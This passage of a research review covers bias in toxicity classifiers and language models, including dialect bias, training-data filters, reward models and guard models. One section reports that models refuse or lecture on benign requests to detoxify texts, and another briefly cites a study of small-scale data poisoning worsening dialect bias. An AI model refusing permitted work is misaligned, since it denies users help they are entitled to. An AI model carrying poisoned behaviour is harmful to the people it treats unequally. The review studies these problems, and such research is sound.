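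The average scores for these sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation model. This difference means little by itself, because Perspective scores toxicity, while the general models were asked to rate hate speech. It is more useful to compare how much each system's scores changed with the group.

OpenAI's moderation model gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.81 when they were about Christians and 0.42 when they were about "woke people". Mistral's averages were 0.97 and 0.94. OpenAI's larger gap may reflect its policy, because its hate category covers protected groups, which don't include groups defined by political opinion. Whether that gap is a fault depends on whether a site wants to protect people from abuse of any kind or only to find hate speech.

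Averaged over the seven systems, scores were highest for sentences about sexual orientation (0.82), race (0.79) and gender (0.77), and lower for class (0.58) and level of education (0.56). Part of the difference is because several of the terms for sexual orientation and race were slurs. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the systems' average scores was above 0.2.

General language models can treat groups differently both in the scores they give and in the threshold above which they flag a sentence. Fasching and Lelkes asked each model for a score and a yes-or-no label, then fitted a curve to find the score at which a "yes" became more likely than a "no". For Mistral Large, this threshold was about 0.4 for Christians and about 0.5 for Asian people, so the same score could lead to different labels. The dedicated moderation models appeared to use one threshold for all groups,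 about 0.40 for OpenAI's and 0.63 for Mistral's, so only their scores could treat groups differently. The threshold estimates are unreliable for the worst slurs because some models flagged nearly every sentence that contained one, which left almost no unflagged sentences to fit a curve to.

Friendly sentences without slurs caused few problems. Most systems gave them average scores below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's moderation model averaged about 0.1. Mistral's model scored positive sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives, but many sites would want to remove praise of white nationalists.

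The systems disagreed most when a friendly sentence contained a slur, as in "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was a racial one against black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the sentences from 0.86 to 1.00, and OpenAI's moderation model scored them from 0.02 to 0.14. A site that switched from Claude to OpenAI's model could go from removing nearly all such posts, including those by people who have reclaimed the word, to removing nearly none.

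Model size doesn't seem to explain these differences well. Mistral's moderation model, which has eight billion parameters, and its far larger general model had the two highest averages of the seven. This suggests that the developer's choices matter more, but the evidence is a single pair of models, one of which was trained specifically for moderation.

All these tests change the group a text is about. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) instead added information about the speaker's ethnicity, either by stating it or by rewriting the text in a dialect. Some hate speech verdicts from four language models flipped, and the rate varied with the ethnicity, the type of clue and the model's size.

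### When a model refuses to answer

A prompted classifier may also refuse to label a text. Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that used pejorative terms for a group. A site that relies on the model then has no decision for those texts. If refusals are more common for texts about some groups, error rates calculated from the remaining answers won't reflect all of the unequal treatment.

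Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested nine models on a related task, rewriting hateful or offensive texts to remove the toxicity while keeping the meaning. Since the request is benign, they treated every refusal as an error. They also counted answers that rewrote the text but added a moral lecture. Refusal rates in three English collections ranged from about 3% to 32%.

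To compare types of group, they calculated a ratio for each category c:

R(c) = share of refused texts in category c / share of all texts in category c

A ratio of 1 means that the category made up the same share of the texts the models refused as of all texts. If 10% of all texts concerned nationality, the ratio in the table implies that about 16% of the refused texts did.

| Category | Ratio, averaged over nine models |
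|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Disability | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

The low ratio for gender is at least consistent with Wang and Song's audit, in which some models treated hostility to women as less serious than the same hostility to others. However, the ratios do not account for how toxic the texts were. The models refused more toxic texts more often, so nationality could have a high ratio partly because the texts about it were harsher. Im and colleagues also used another language model, Phi-4, to identify the refusals and the categories. On a sample of 200 answers, its refusal labels matched those of one of the human raters 83.5% of the time.

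Im and colleagues conclude that refusals are largely independent of model size. Mixtral, the larger of two models from Mistral, had the lowest refusal rate of the nine models on one collection (3.7%) and the highest on another (32.5%). But the models they compare differ in post-training as well as size. For example, they compare Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters to Gemma 3 with 27 billion, and Google changed more than the size between those two generations. Models learn to refuse mainly in post-training, so differences in post-training could easily hide an effect of size or make one appear where there is none.

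Refusals also varied with language. Gemma 2 refused more than 40% of the Spanish texts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese ones. Im and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini refused so few Chinese texts because it failed to recognise abuse in them, as developers concentrate their safety training on English. The most over-represented category was political ideology in Chinese and Korean, and race and ethnicity in German. The texts came from a different collection in each language, so some of these differences may come from the texts rather than the models.

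## Does scale help when identity shows only in dialect?

A text in African American English often names no group. Post-training can teach a model to be careful with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", but a sentence like "I saw his ass yesterday", which means "I saw him yesterday" in this dialect, contains no such word. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave the dialect sentence a toxicity score of 0.95 and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 0.06.

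African American English has its own grammar. For example, "He be working out" means that he works out regularly. The dialect is common among African Americans, but many of them use it only sometimes or never, and some people of other races use it too. Bias against the dialect is therefore related to racial bias but not identical to it.

### Flag rates for tweets in two dialects

Sap and colleagues studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one with about 25,000 tweets and one with about 100,000. They used a program to estimate the probability that each tweet was in African American English. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one. They then trained a small neural network on each collection and compared its errors.

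| Training tweets | Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Wrongly labelled "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 | Wrongly labelled harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 | Wrongly labelled "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | Wrongly labelled harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Raters had labelled 77% of that collection offensive, and they labelled tweets in African American English offensive more often than others. A classifier that calls nearly all tweets in the dialect offensive will therefore usually agree with the raters. A developer who compared only accuracy would have thought the classifier worked better for speakers of the dialect.

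In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections, including the two above. They ran each classifier on tweets by people who wrote mostly in one dialect. These tweets were unlabelled, so the table gives the share each classifier flagged, not its error rate.

| Training tweets and who labelled them | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
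|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783, crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 24,783, crowdworkers | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 91,951, crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| 91,951, crowdworkers | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| 20,360, researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 16,849, researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 6,909, activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Even a classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists flagged black-aligned tweets almost twice as often as white-aligned ones. The one clear exception, which the table leaves out, was the "racism" label in the classifier trained on 16,849 tweets. That classifier gave the label to 0.1% of black-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets.

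Davidson and colleagues chose a simple method, logistic regression on words and short phrases, and avoided pretraining because it might add its own bias. A dialect gap can therefore come from the labelled examples alone, as the third view predicts.

### Telling raters about the dialect

Raters usually see a tweet without knowing who wrote it. Sap and colleagues tested whether this affects their labels by having separate groups of workers rate the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets. Another also saw each tweet's estimated dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race.

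In 42.5% of their answers about tweets in African American English, workers in the first group said that the tweet could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% among workers who were shown the tweet's dialect and 30.1% among those told to consider the author's race. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them, only the instruction about race made a significant difference.

About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues also did not train a classifier on the new ratings, so the experiment does not show how much labels from better-informed raters would narrow the gap. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that raters with stronger racist beliefs are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, so information about dialect would not affect all raters equally.

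### Swear words, grammar and estimated dialect

These studies can be criticised for comparing different tweets and using a program to identify the dialect. The program relies on word choice, and some of the words that suggest African American English may also be words that raters find offensive. The tweets can also differ in topic. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) identified two topics that were especially common in abusive tweets, one of which was strongly associated with African American English.

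Sap and colleagues partly answered the objection by running their classifiers on tweets from users who had reported their own race. The classifier trained on the smaller collection gave the "offensive" label an average probability of 20.0% for tweets by African American users and 13.5% for tweets by white users. The ratio is about 1.5, compared with about 2.1 when the program sorted tweets by dialect. A smaller ratio makes sense because African American users do not write every tweet in the dialect. But this check does not rule out a difference in swearing between the two groups.

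To control for vocabulary, Davidson and colleagues compared tweets that contained the same word. One such word was a reclaimed slur that appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. The classifier trained on 24,783 tweets labelled almost every tweet with this word either hateful or offensive, whatever the dialect, but the split between the two labels differed. It chose "offensive" more often for black-aligned tweets (41.8% against 34.7%) and "hate" more often for white-aligned ones (64.5% against 57.8%).

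The slur explains only a small part of the overall gap, though. This classifier flagged 22.2% of all black-aligned tweets as offensive or hateful and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. The other word the researchers tested, a common sexist insult, appeared in 1.7% of black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned ones. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing either word, the difference in how often the two groups used them would account for only about 3.3 of the 13.8 points. Other swear words could explain much of the rest.

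Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested the effect of swearing more directly. They fine-tuned a BERT classifier on each of the collections Sap and colleagues had used. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 African American English tweets with milder words of similar meaning.

| Label | Original tweets | Tweets with milder words |
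|---|---|---|
| Offensive (first classifier) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Abusive (second classifier) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hate (second classifier) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words clearly affect the label, but the first classifier still labeled 64% of the reworded tweets offensive. In a sample of 50 reworded tweets, 78% had no swearing left and kept their original meaning. If the same share of the full set was reworded successfully, the classifier labeled more than half of those tweets offensive, even assuming it also flagged every tweet where the rewording failed. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed the effect of swear words, but the size of the effect depended on how they chose the replacements.

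Grammar seemed to matter little. The first classifier labelled 28.5% of all 50,000 tweets in the study offensive, compared with 27.9% of those with constructions such as "he be" and 28.7% of those with words such as "ain't". However, all the tweets were in African American English, so those without these features may have had other features of the dialect. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger test would compare each construction with its standard English equivalent.

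A more recent result has the same problem with swearing. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) ran Toxic-BERT on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for standard American English, which the paper describes as 1.8 times higher. The score for "identity hate" was 8.8 times higher. But the median toxicity score for African American English was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must have raised the average, possibly those with swear words or slurs. Ghimire did not match the tweets by meaning and assumed that all of them were harmless, so the ratio does not measure how much the dialect itself adds to a score.

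The best answer to the objection about content comes from emotion classification, a task close to sentiment classification. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested whether emotion classifiers detect anger where there is none. The researchers collected labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles and, for tweets with many features of African American English, used only the judgements of African American raters fluent in the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular classifier based on BERT, wrongly detected anger in 25% of non-angry tweets in standard English and 60% of those in African American English. In general, the GPT and BERT-based models made this error more than twice as often on African American English as on standard English.

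In this study, raters who knew the dialect decided whether a tweet was angry, so swearing alone could not make it count as angry. Their labels depended less on profanity than those of the models or of raters from outside the group. Only three raters knew the dialect, but they tended to see more anger in tweets than outsiders did, which should have made false positives less likely.

### Covert prejudice in larger models

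None of these studies compares small and large versions of one model. The best-known evidence on size comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The paper measured what language models associate with a person who writes in a dialect, which is closer to upstream bias. It did not measure toxicity labels.

Their method adapts an experiment from linguistics in which people listen to speakers of two dialects and judge their character. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations of the same tweets into standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various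 adjectives. For an adjective x and n pairs of texts, the association score is

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [ P(x | African American English) / P(x | standard English) ]

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. If "lazy" were twice as likely after the African American English version of every pair, its score would be log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers also used 2,000 tweets that did not match in meaning, which are more realistic because people who use different dialects often write about different things. The results were similar overall.

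The 12 models tested were several sizes of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives came from studies, beginning in 1933, that asked Americans to choose traits for ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The models' associations were more negative than those in any of the human studies. When the prompts instead named a person's race, the associations were much more positive, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they were all positive.

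Dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. The trials are unrealistic, but the tests isolate the effect of dialect.

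To study size, Hofmann and colleagues measured the strength of a model's stereotypes as

δ = average q of stereotyped adjectives − average q of other adjectives

The comparison across model sizes used the 1933 stereotypes and divided the models into four groups, with boundaries at 150 million, 350 million and 10 billion parameters. Larger models predicted text in African American English better and showed weaker stereotypes when the prompt named race, but they showed stronger stereotypes when only the dialect differed.

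The group above 10 billion parameters seems to contain only GPT-3.5, because the sample counts fit a single model and GPT-4 did not provide all the necessary probabilities. Unlike the smaller models, GPT-3.5 had also been post-trained with human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers. A separate comparison with its predecessor, GPT-3, shows what that training may have changed.

| Measure | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback | Significant difference? |
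|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of stereotypes, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 | Yes |
| Favourability of adjectives, race named (−2 to 2) | 0.221 | 1.047 | Yes |
| Strength of stereotypes, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 | No |
| Favourability of adjectives, dialect only (−2 to 2) | −1.146 | −1.029 | No |

Human feedback probably explains part of the improvement in larger models when race is named. It is a weaker explanation for the increase in covert stereotypes, because human feedback made no significant difference to them. Within the GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 families, the models also had the same architecture and training data and differed only in size. The evidence that larger models have stronger covert stereotypes is therefore fairly good up to about three billion parameters, but above that it depends on one model.

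Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or errors could not adequately explain the results. Individual constructions, including "be" for regular actions, also evoked the stereotypes. This differs from what Harris and colleagues found for grammar, but they measured labels, and a model can associate a construction with a lazy writer without labeling the text offensive.

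Models also associated the dialect with the adjectives "rude" and "aggressive", which come close to the definition of toxicity. Such associations could plausibly raise toxicity scores, but the study does not test this.

### Naming a dialect, naming a race

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. They asked each model to assign adjectives to two writers or make decisions about them, such as which one should apply for work as a farmworker and which as a psychiatrist. In one version of the test, the model saw the same Wikipedia passage in dialect and in standard German. In the other, the prompt said only that one writer used a dialect.

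Naming the dialect produced more bias than showing it in 70% of the significant differences for adjectives and 88% of those for decisions. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, by contrast, models were more positive when the prompt named race. Post-training often covers racism, while few developers are likely to have trained a model to be careful about Bavarian. Naming a group may therefore reduce bias only if post-training covers that group.

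The researchers also compared the larger and smaller models in four families, separately for each of six traits. The table counts only significant differences.

| Test | Larger model more biased, dialect named | Larger model more biased, dialect shown |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 14 of 19 | 18 of 20 |
| Decisions | 17 of 18 | 22 of 22 |

This is the most consistent evidence that larger models are more biased against dialects, and it includes models with up to 72 billion parameters. However, the test puts two writers side by side, the format in which Marcuzzi and colleagues found unusually strong preferences. Larger models may also score higher because they are better at recognising the dialect. A small model that fails to recognise it would assign the adjectives more or less at random and score close to zero. The models were usually more biased against dialect text than against standard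 German with random errors, so unusual spelling alone does not explain the bias.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B respond to dialect and to stated identity. They asked the models to complete sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male", while others gave the instruction in African American or Singaporean English. When users said they were Black, the models refused more often. When the instruction was in dialect, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were more negative, especially about politics and religion.

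This supports the idea that post-training makes models react to explicit identity terms and overlook dialect. But the researchers wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model, and only the instruction was in dialect. They also measured the text that models wrote, not how they classified someone else's. The same applies to a finding that favours the second view: after training on a small amount of tainted data, Llama models wrote more toxic replies to African American English, and the effect was stronger in larger models, as Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) report in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*

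Post-training may even add to the problem. Developers often use a reward model to score answers during this stage. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on African American texts.

### Toxicity and hate labels at different sizes

Few studies have asked language models of different sizes to label dialect text as toxic or hateful. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, asked three models to rate texts in 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups, most of them produced by software. They defined a model's dialectal consistency across m dialects as

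C = 1 − (1/m) × Σ |accuracy on the standard variety − accuracy on the dialect|

Consistency scores showed no clear trend with model size. They were 98.4% for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 91.8% for one with 8 billion and 98.5% for one with 12 billion. The models came from different developers, which makes any effect of size hard to see. A model can also be consistent and still biased, because equal accuracy can hide different kinds of error. The models agreed with human ratings only about 49% of the time, so they were often consistently wrong.

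*Who Speaks Matters* makes a more direct comparison, using 3,000 posts, 600 of them hateful. The researchers stated the speaker's identity with a phrase such as "The Indian person said" and had Llama 3 8B write the dialect versions. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed, averaged over African American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean speakers.

| Model | African American, stated | African American, dialect | Five groups, stated | Five groups, dialect |
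|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0% | 14.4% | 18.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.7% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 11.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3% | 20.0% | 11.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.3% | 8.5% | 2.0% | 9.6% |

In the Llama pair, the larger model changed its verdict about 80% less often than the smaller one when the speaker's identity was stated, but only about 20% less often when the post was in dialect. The two models were about equally accurate on the original posts (95% and 96%), so accuracy does not explain the difference. GPT-4 Turbo improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo in both tests, but OpenAI has not published their sizes, and the newer model was also more accurate on the original posts (99% against 82%).

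These rates count changed verdicts in either direction, so they don't measure identity gaps. In the two stronger models, "not hateful" verdicts usually stayed the same, while some "hateful" ones became "not hateful". This pattern would produce more missed hate than wrongly flagged dialect. Still, harmless posts were more likely to be called hateful in the African American and Jamaican versions than in the other dialects.

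The rewriting may have caused many of the changes. In one example, a wish to shoot children became talk of a "bashing" in the British version, and the model's verdict changed to "not hateful". Rewriting posts in British dialect changed 12.6% of each Llama model's verdicts. For the larger model, this was more than African American English changed, which is hard to attribute to prejudice against British speakers. Also rewriting each post in standard English would show how many verdicts change without any dialect, and whether the larger model's remaining 10.1% for African American English is higher than that.

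## Do biased classifiers pass their errors to the larger models trained with them?

Some of the errors that large language models make on dialect and identity could come from smaller classifiers, because developers use toxicity classifiers to choose the text that larger models learn from. The route has four steps:

1. A classifier such as Perspective scores the documents in a collection of web text.
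2. The developer deletes those that score above a threshold.
3. The developer pretrains a large language model on the rest.
4. The same classifier scores the model's output to show how toxic it is.

If a classifier overestimates the toxicity of harmless text about gay people, using it as a filter removes more of that text from the larger model's training data, and using it as a grader gives the model a worse score for producing such text. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this loop amplifies Perspective's errors. Their review found dozens of papers that used Perspective as a filter or a grader, but they acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative. Researchers have measured the filters' bias and some effects on the models trained afterwards, but the effect on those models' own toxicity labels is mostly inferred.

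### What the filters delete

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web text and counted how many mentions of real people each removed. At a high threshold of 0.8, Perspective removed only 0.11% to 0.13% of mentions in every group they compared. A simpler classifier, trained on Jigsaw's comments and used by the developers of the pretraining collection Dolma, removed 0.3% of mentions of men and 0.7% to 0.9% of mentions of women.

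Not all of that gender gap is error, because the occupation that the classifiers and word lists removed most often for Western women was pornographic actor. The test looked for the names of well-known people, so it would miss a bias against words such as "gay".

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) with a version made without its filter for "bad" words. By their counts, the filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those a program identified as African American English. The 37% is rough, because raters who speak the dialect found its features in fewer than half of the documents they checked. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters, and most were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American English.

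### Training a model on filtered text

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, carried out the first three steps with 1.4-billion-parameter models. They deleted C4 documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the collection respectively. These thresholds are very strict, since only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more.

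The filtering made the models less toxic, according to both Perspective and human raters. But the texts that Perspective still flagged were increasingly about identity. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the unfiltered model's texts and in 4.1% of those that Perspective flagged. For the model trained with the strictest filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged texts. The share for "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

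The share of flagged texts that contain "gay" can rise sevenfold even if the filtered model writes about gay people no more often than before. Suppose 41 of 1,000 flagged texts contain the word. If filtering reduces the flagged texts to 136 and all 41 remain, the share rises from 4.1% to 30%. One of the researchers checked 50 random continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. Some false positives had nothing to do with identity, such as a description of a Belgian-style ale that scored 0.90.

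Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text, especially text by or about marginalised groups. The usual measure is the loss per token, where lower is better:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(token i | all earlier tokens)

Before filtering, the model's loss was almost equal for sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more for sentences about female actors. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans started with the lowest loss and had the largest increase. Tweets in African American English already had a higher loss than white-aligned tweets (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened that gap.

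Overall, the strictest filter reduced predictive ability about as much as shrinking the model to 417 million parameters did. A biased filter could therefore cancel some of what a developer gains from a larger model. Part of the reduction may come from having less text to train on. Training a model on a random 22% of the documents would test this.

Severe bias can also have little effect on a model's loss. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that screens a model's finished texts. If the filter accepts every kind of text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the per-token loss on an n-token text by at most −ln(ε)/n. For a 100-token text and an ε of one in 100 million, that limit is 0.18, so a filter could block nearly every text about female actors and barely change the loss.

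### Steering a finished model

Developers can also use toxicity labels to change a model after pretraining. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four such methods to GPT-2 medium, all of which relied on labels from Civil Comments. One method trained the model further on harmless comments. The others used a toxicity classifier or a second language model to steer GPT-2's output or pick the least toxic of several texts.

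Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. One steering method, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. They tested another method, GeDi, at different strengths. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. With strong GeDi steering, it was almost 400 times as high, though steering this strong makes the model's predictions worse in general.

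The dialect comparison used tweets matched in meaning, so topic cannot explain the gap. Crowdworkers also judged the steered models worse at continuing African American English prompts. They preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often after these prompts as after white-aligned ones.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the link between identity or dialect and toxicity in the labelled comments. That is plausible, since classifiers show the same link, but the methods were also trained on online comments and tested on tweets. If African American English is rarer in those comments than in the tweets, unfamiliarity with the dialect could explain part of the damage.

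### Grading with the same tool

Welbl and colleagues gave their models the beginnings of tweets in both dialects, then had Perspective and human raters score the continuations. Perspective's figure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5, while the human figure is an average score from 0 to 1.

| Model and judge | African American English prompts | White-aligned prompts |
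|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, Perspective | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Unfiltered, human raters | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter, Perspective | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Strictest filter, human raters | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective's scores showed a dialect gap in both models, but the human raters found no clear gap in either. The raters saw only 100 texts for each combination, and a worst-of-25 measure is not directly comparable with an average. Still, a developer who relied on Perspective alone could have tried to correct a difference that the raters did not see.

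Perspective's scoring also changed without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text openings used to test language models. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper reports 49%.

They also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark. The scores of 13 models changed, which shifted the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd when the share of its output that counted as toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

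Newer Perspective scores may be better, since Jigsaw could have corrected false positives. But retraining Perspective does not restore documents that a developer deleted using an older version, so a model pretrained on the filtered collection would still lack them.

### Reward models

The reward models that score answers during post-training can also pass bias to language models. They learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated all the texts into African American English using rules for grammar and spelling, then checked how often each reward model still scored the better answer higher.

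Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave a number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Two of the reward models come from the same family, InternLM2, and have 1.8 and 20 billion parameters. The larger was more accurate on the original texts (89% against 83%), but both lost four points on the translated ones. The larger also had a stronger preference for mainstream English answers to African American English prompts (0.69 standard deviations against 0.42). This is only one pair of models, so it can't establish a trend with size.

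Some of the effect may come from the translation rules. Every reward model scored mainstream English higher on the translated texts. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or spoken, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. However, these pairs had no prompts and did not resemble the material that reward models usually score.

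Mire and colleagues did not train a language model with any of these reward models. A preference for mainstream English might teach a model to avoid writing in the dialect without teaching it that the dialect is toxic. Hofmann and colleagues found that human feedback made no significant difference to stereotypes about dialect.

### Does the larger model misclassify the same groups?

The closest test of this last step is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), in which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on text filtered with Perspective at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.95. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collections of offensive and hateful text. Any systematic difference between the resulting classifiers must therefore come from pretraining.

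Filtering made the models worse at identifying toxicity. Welbl and colleagues found the same on a smaller scale, where a toxicity classifier built on their strictly filtered model had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered one. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that adding text from the abusive forum 4chan to C4 made toxicity easier to detect in the models' internal representations. But these average results do not show whether the filtered models wrongly flag gay people more often, or miss more attacks on them.

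The direction of the effect is hard to predict, because even a biased filter can weaken the link between a group and toxicity. Let t be the toxic share of a group's mentions before filtering, a the share of toxic mentions that the filter removes, and b the share of harmless ones. Afterwards the toxic share is

t(1 − a) / [ t(1 − a) + (1 − t)(1 − b) ]

which is lower than t whenever a is greater than b. Suppose 100 of 1,000 mentions of gay people are toxic, and the filter removes 90 of those along with 180 of the 900 harmless ones. It has a false positive rate of 20%, yet the toxic share falls from 10% to 1.4%. A model trained on the rest might wrongly flag fewer texts about gay people, although it would know less about them and might miss more abuse. A word list that deletes harmless pages about sexuality but keeps politely worded prejudice could have the opposite effect.

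Fine-tuning would probably hide some of the difference. Steed and colleagues found that pretraining had the most influence on terms missing from the labelled comments, so a prompted classifier is better for detecting inherited errors. Developers can also pass on errors directly by training one classifier on labels produced by another. When Nanda and colleagues did this, the added bias made little difference.

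A direct test would be to pretrain the same model at several sizes on unfiltered text, filtered text and text with random deletions, then prompt each version to label matched sentences about different groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the question of how filters affect trained models to future work.

### After Perspective closes

Jigsaw is not directly helping Perspective's users move to another service. Discourse, which makes forum software, recommends that its users switch to general language models. Hartmann and colleagues examined the main alternatives and found that each still has some of the old problems. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, and its developers warn in the documentation of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name that developers use to call it.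 Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a written policy, but their results then depend on who writes it.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guard models with about eight billion parameters each. Developers use guard models to block unsafe requests and answers. The table shows how often the models flagged web sentences that mentioned different groups.

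| Guard model | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Every sentence had already triggered at least one of four pretraining filters, so these rates don't apply to ordinary web text. The sentences also differed in content. The guard models agreed more with a list of sexual words than with any other filter, so sexual material could explain much of both gaps. Two human annotators would have kept 91.3% of the flagged sentences in a sample of 500, but the researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

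Guard models also flag text for reasons other than toxicity. Among sentences that none of the four filters flagged, 69% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" labels were for intellectual property or privacy. A developer who filtered training text with Llama Guard instead of Perspective would delete different material, so earlier findings about Perspective's bias might not apply.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to allow later comparisons. They recommend using the scores only as a historical reference and prefer human labels for new evaluations. A replacement for Perspective chosen because it reproduces its scores would also reproduce its errors.

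## Does the answer depend on how the gap is measured?

Two researchers can compare the same two classifiers and disagree about whether the larger one is fairer, without either making a mistake. Take again the invented classifier that wrongly flags 12% of harmless comments that name a group and 3% of those that don't. Suppose a larger model wrongly flags 4% and 0.5%.

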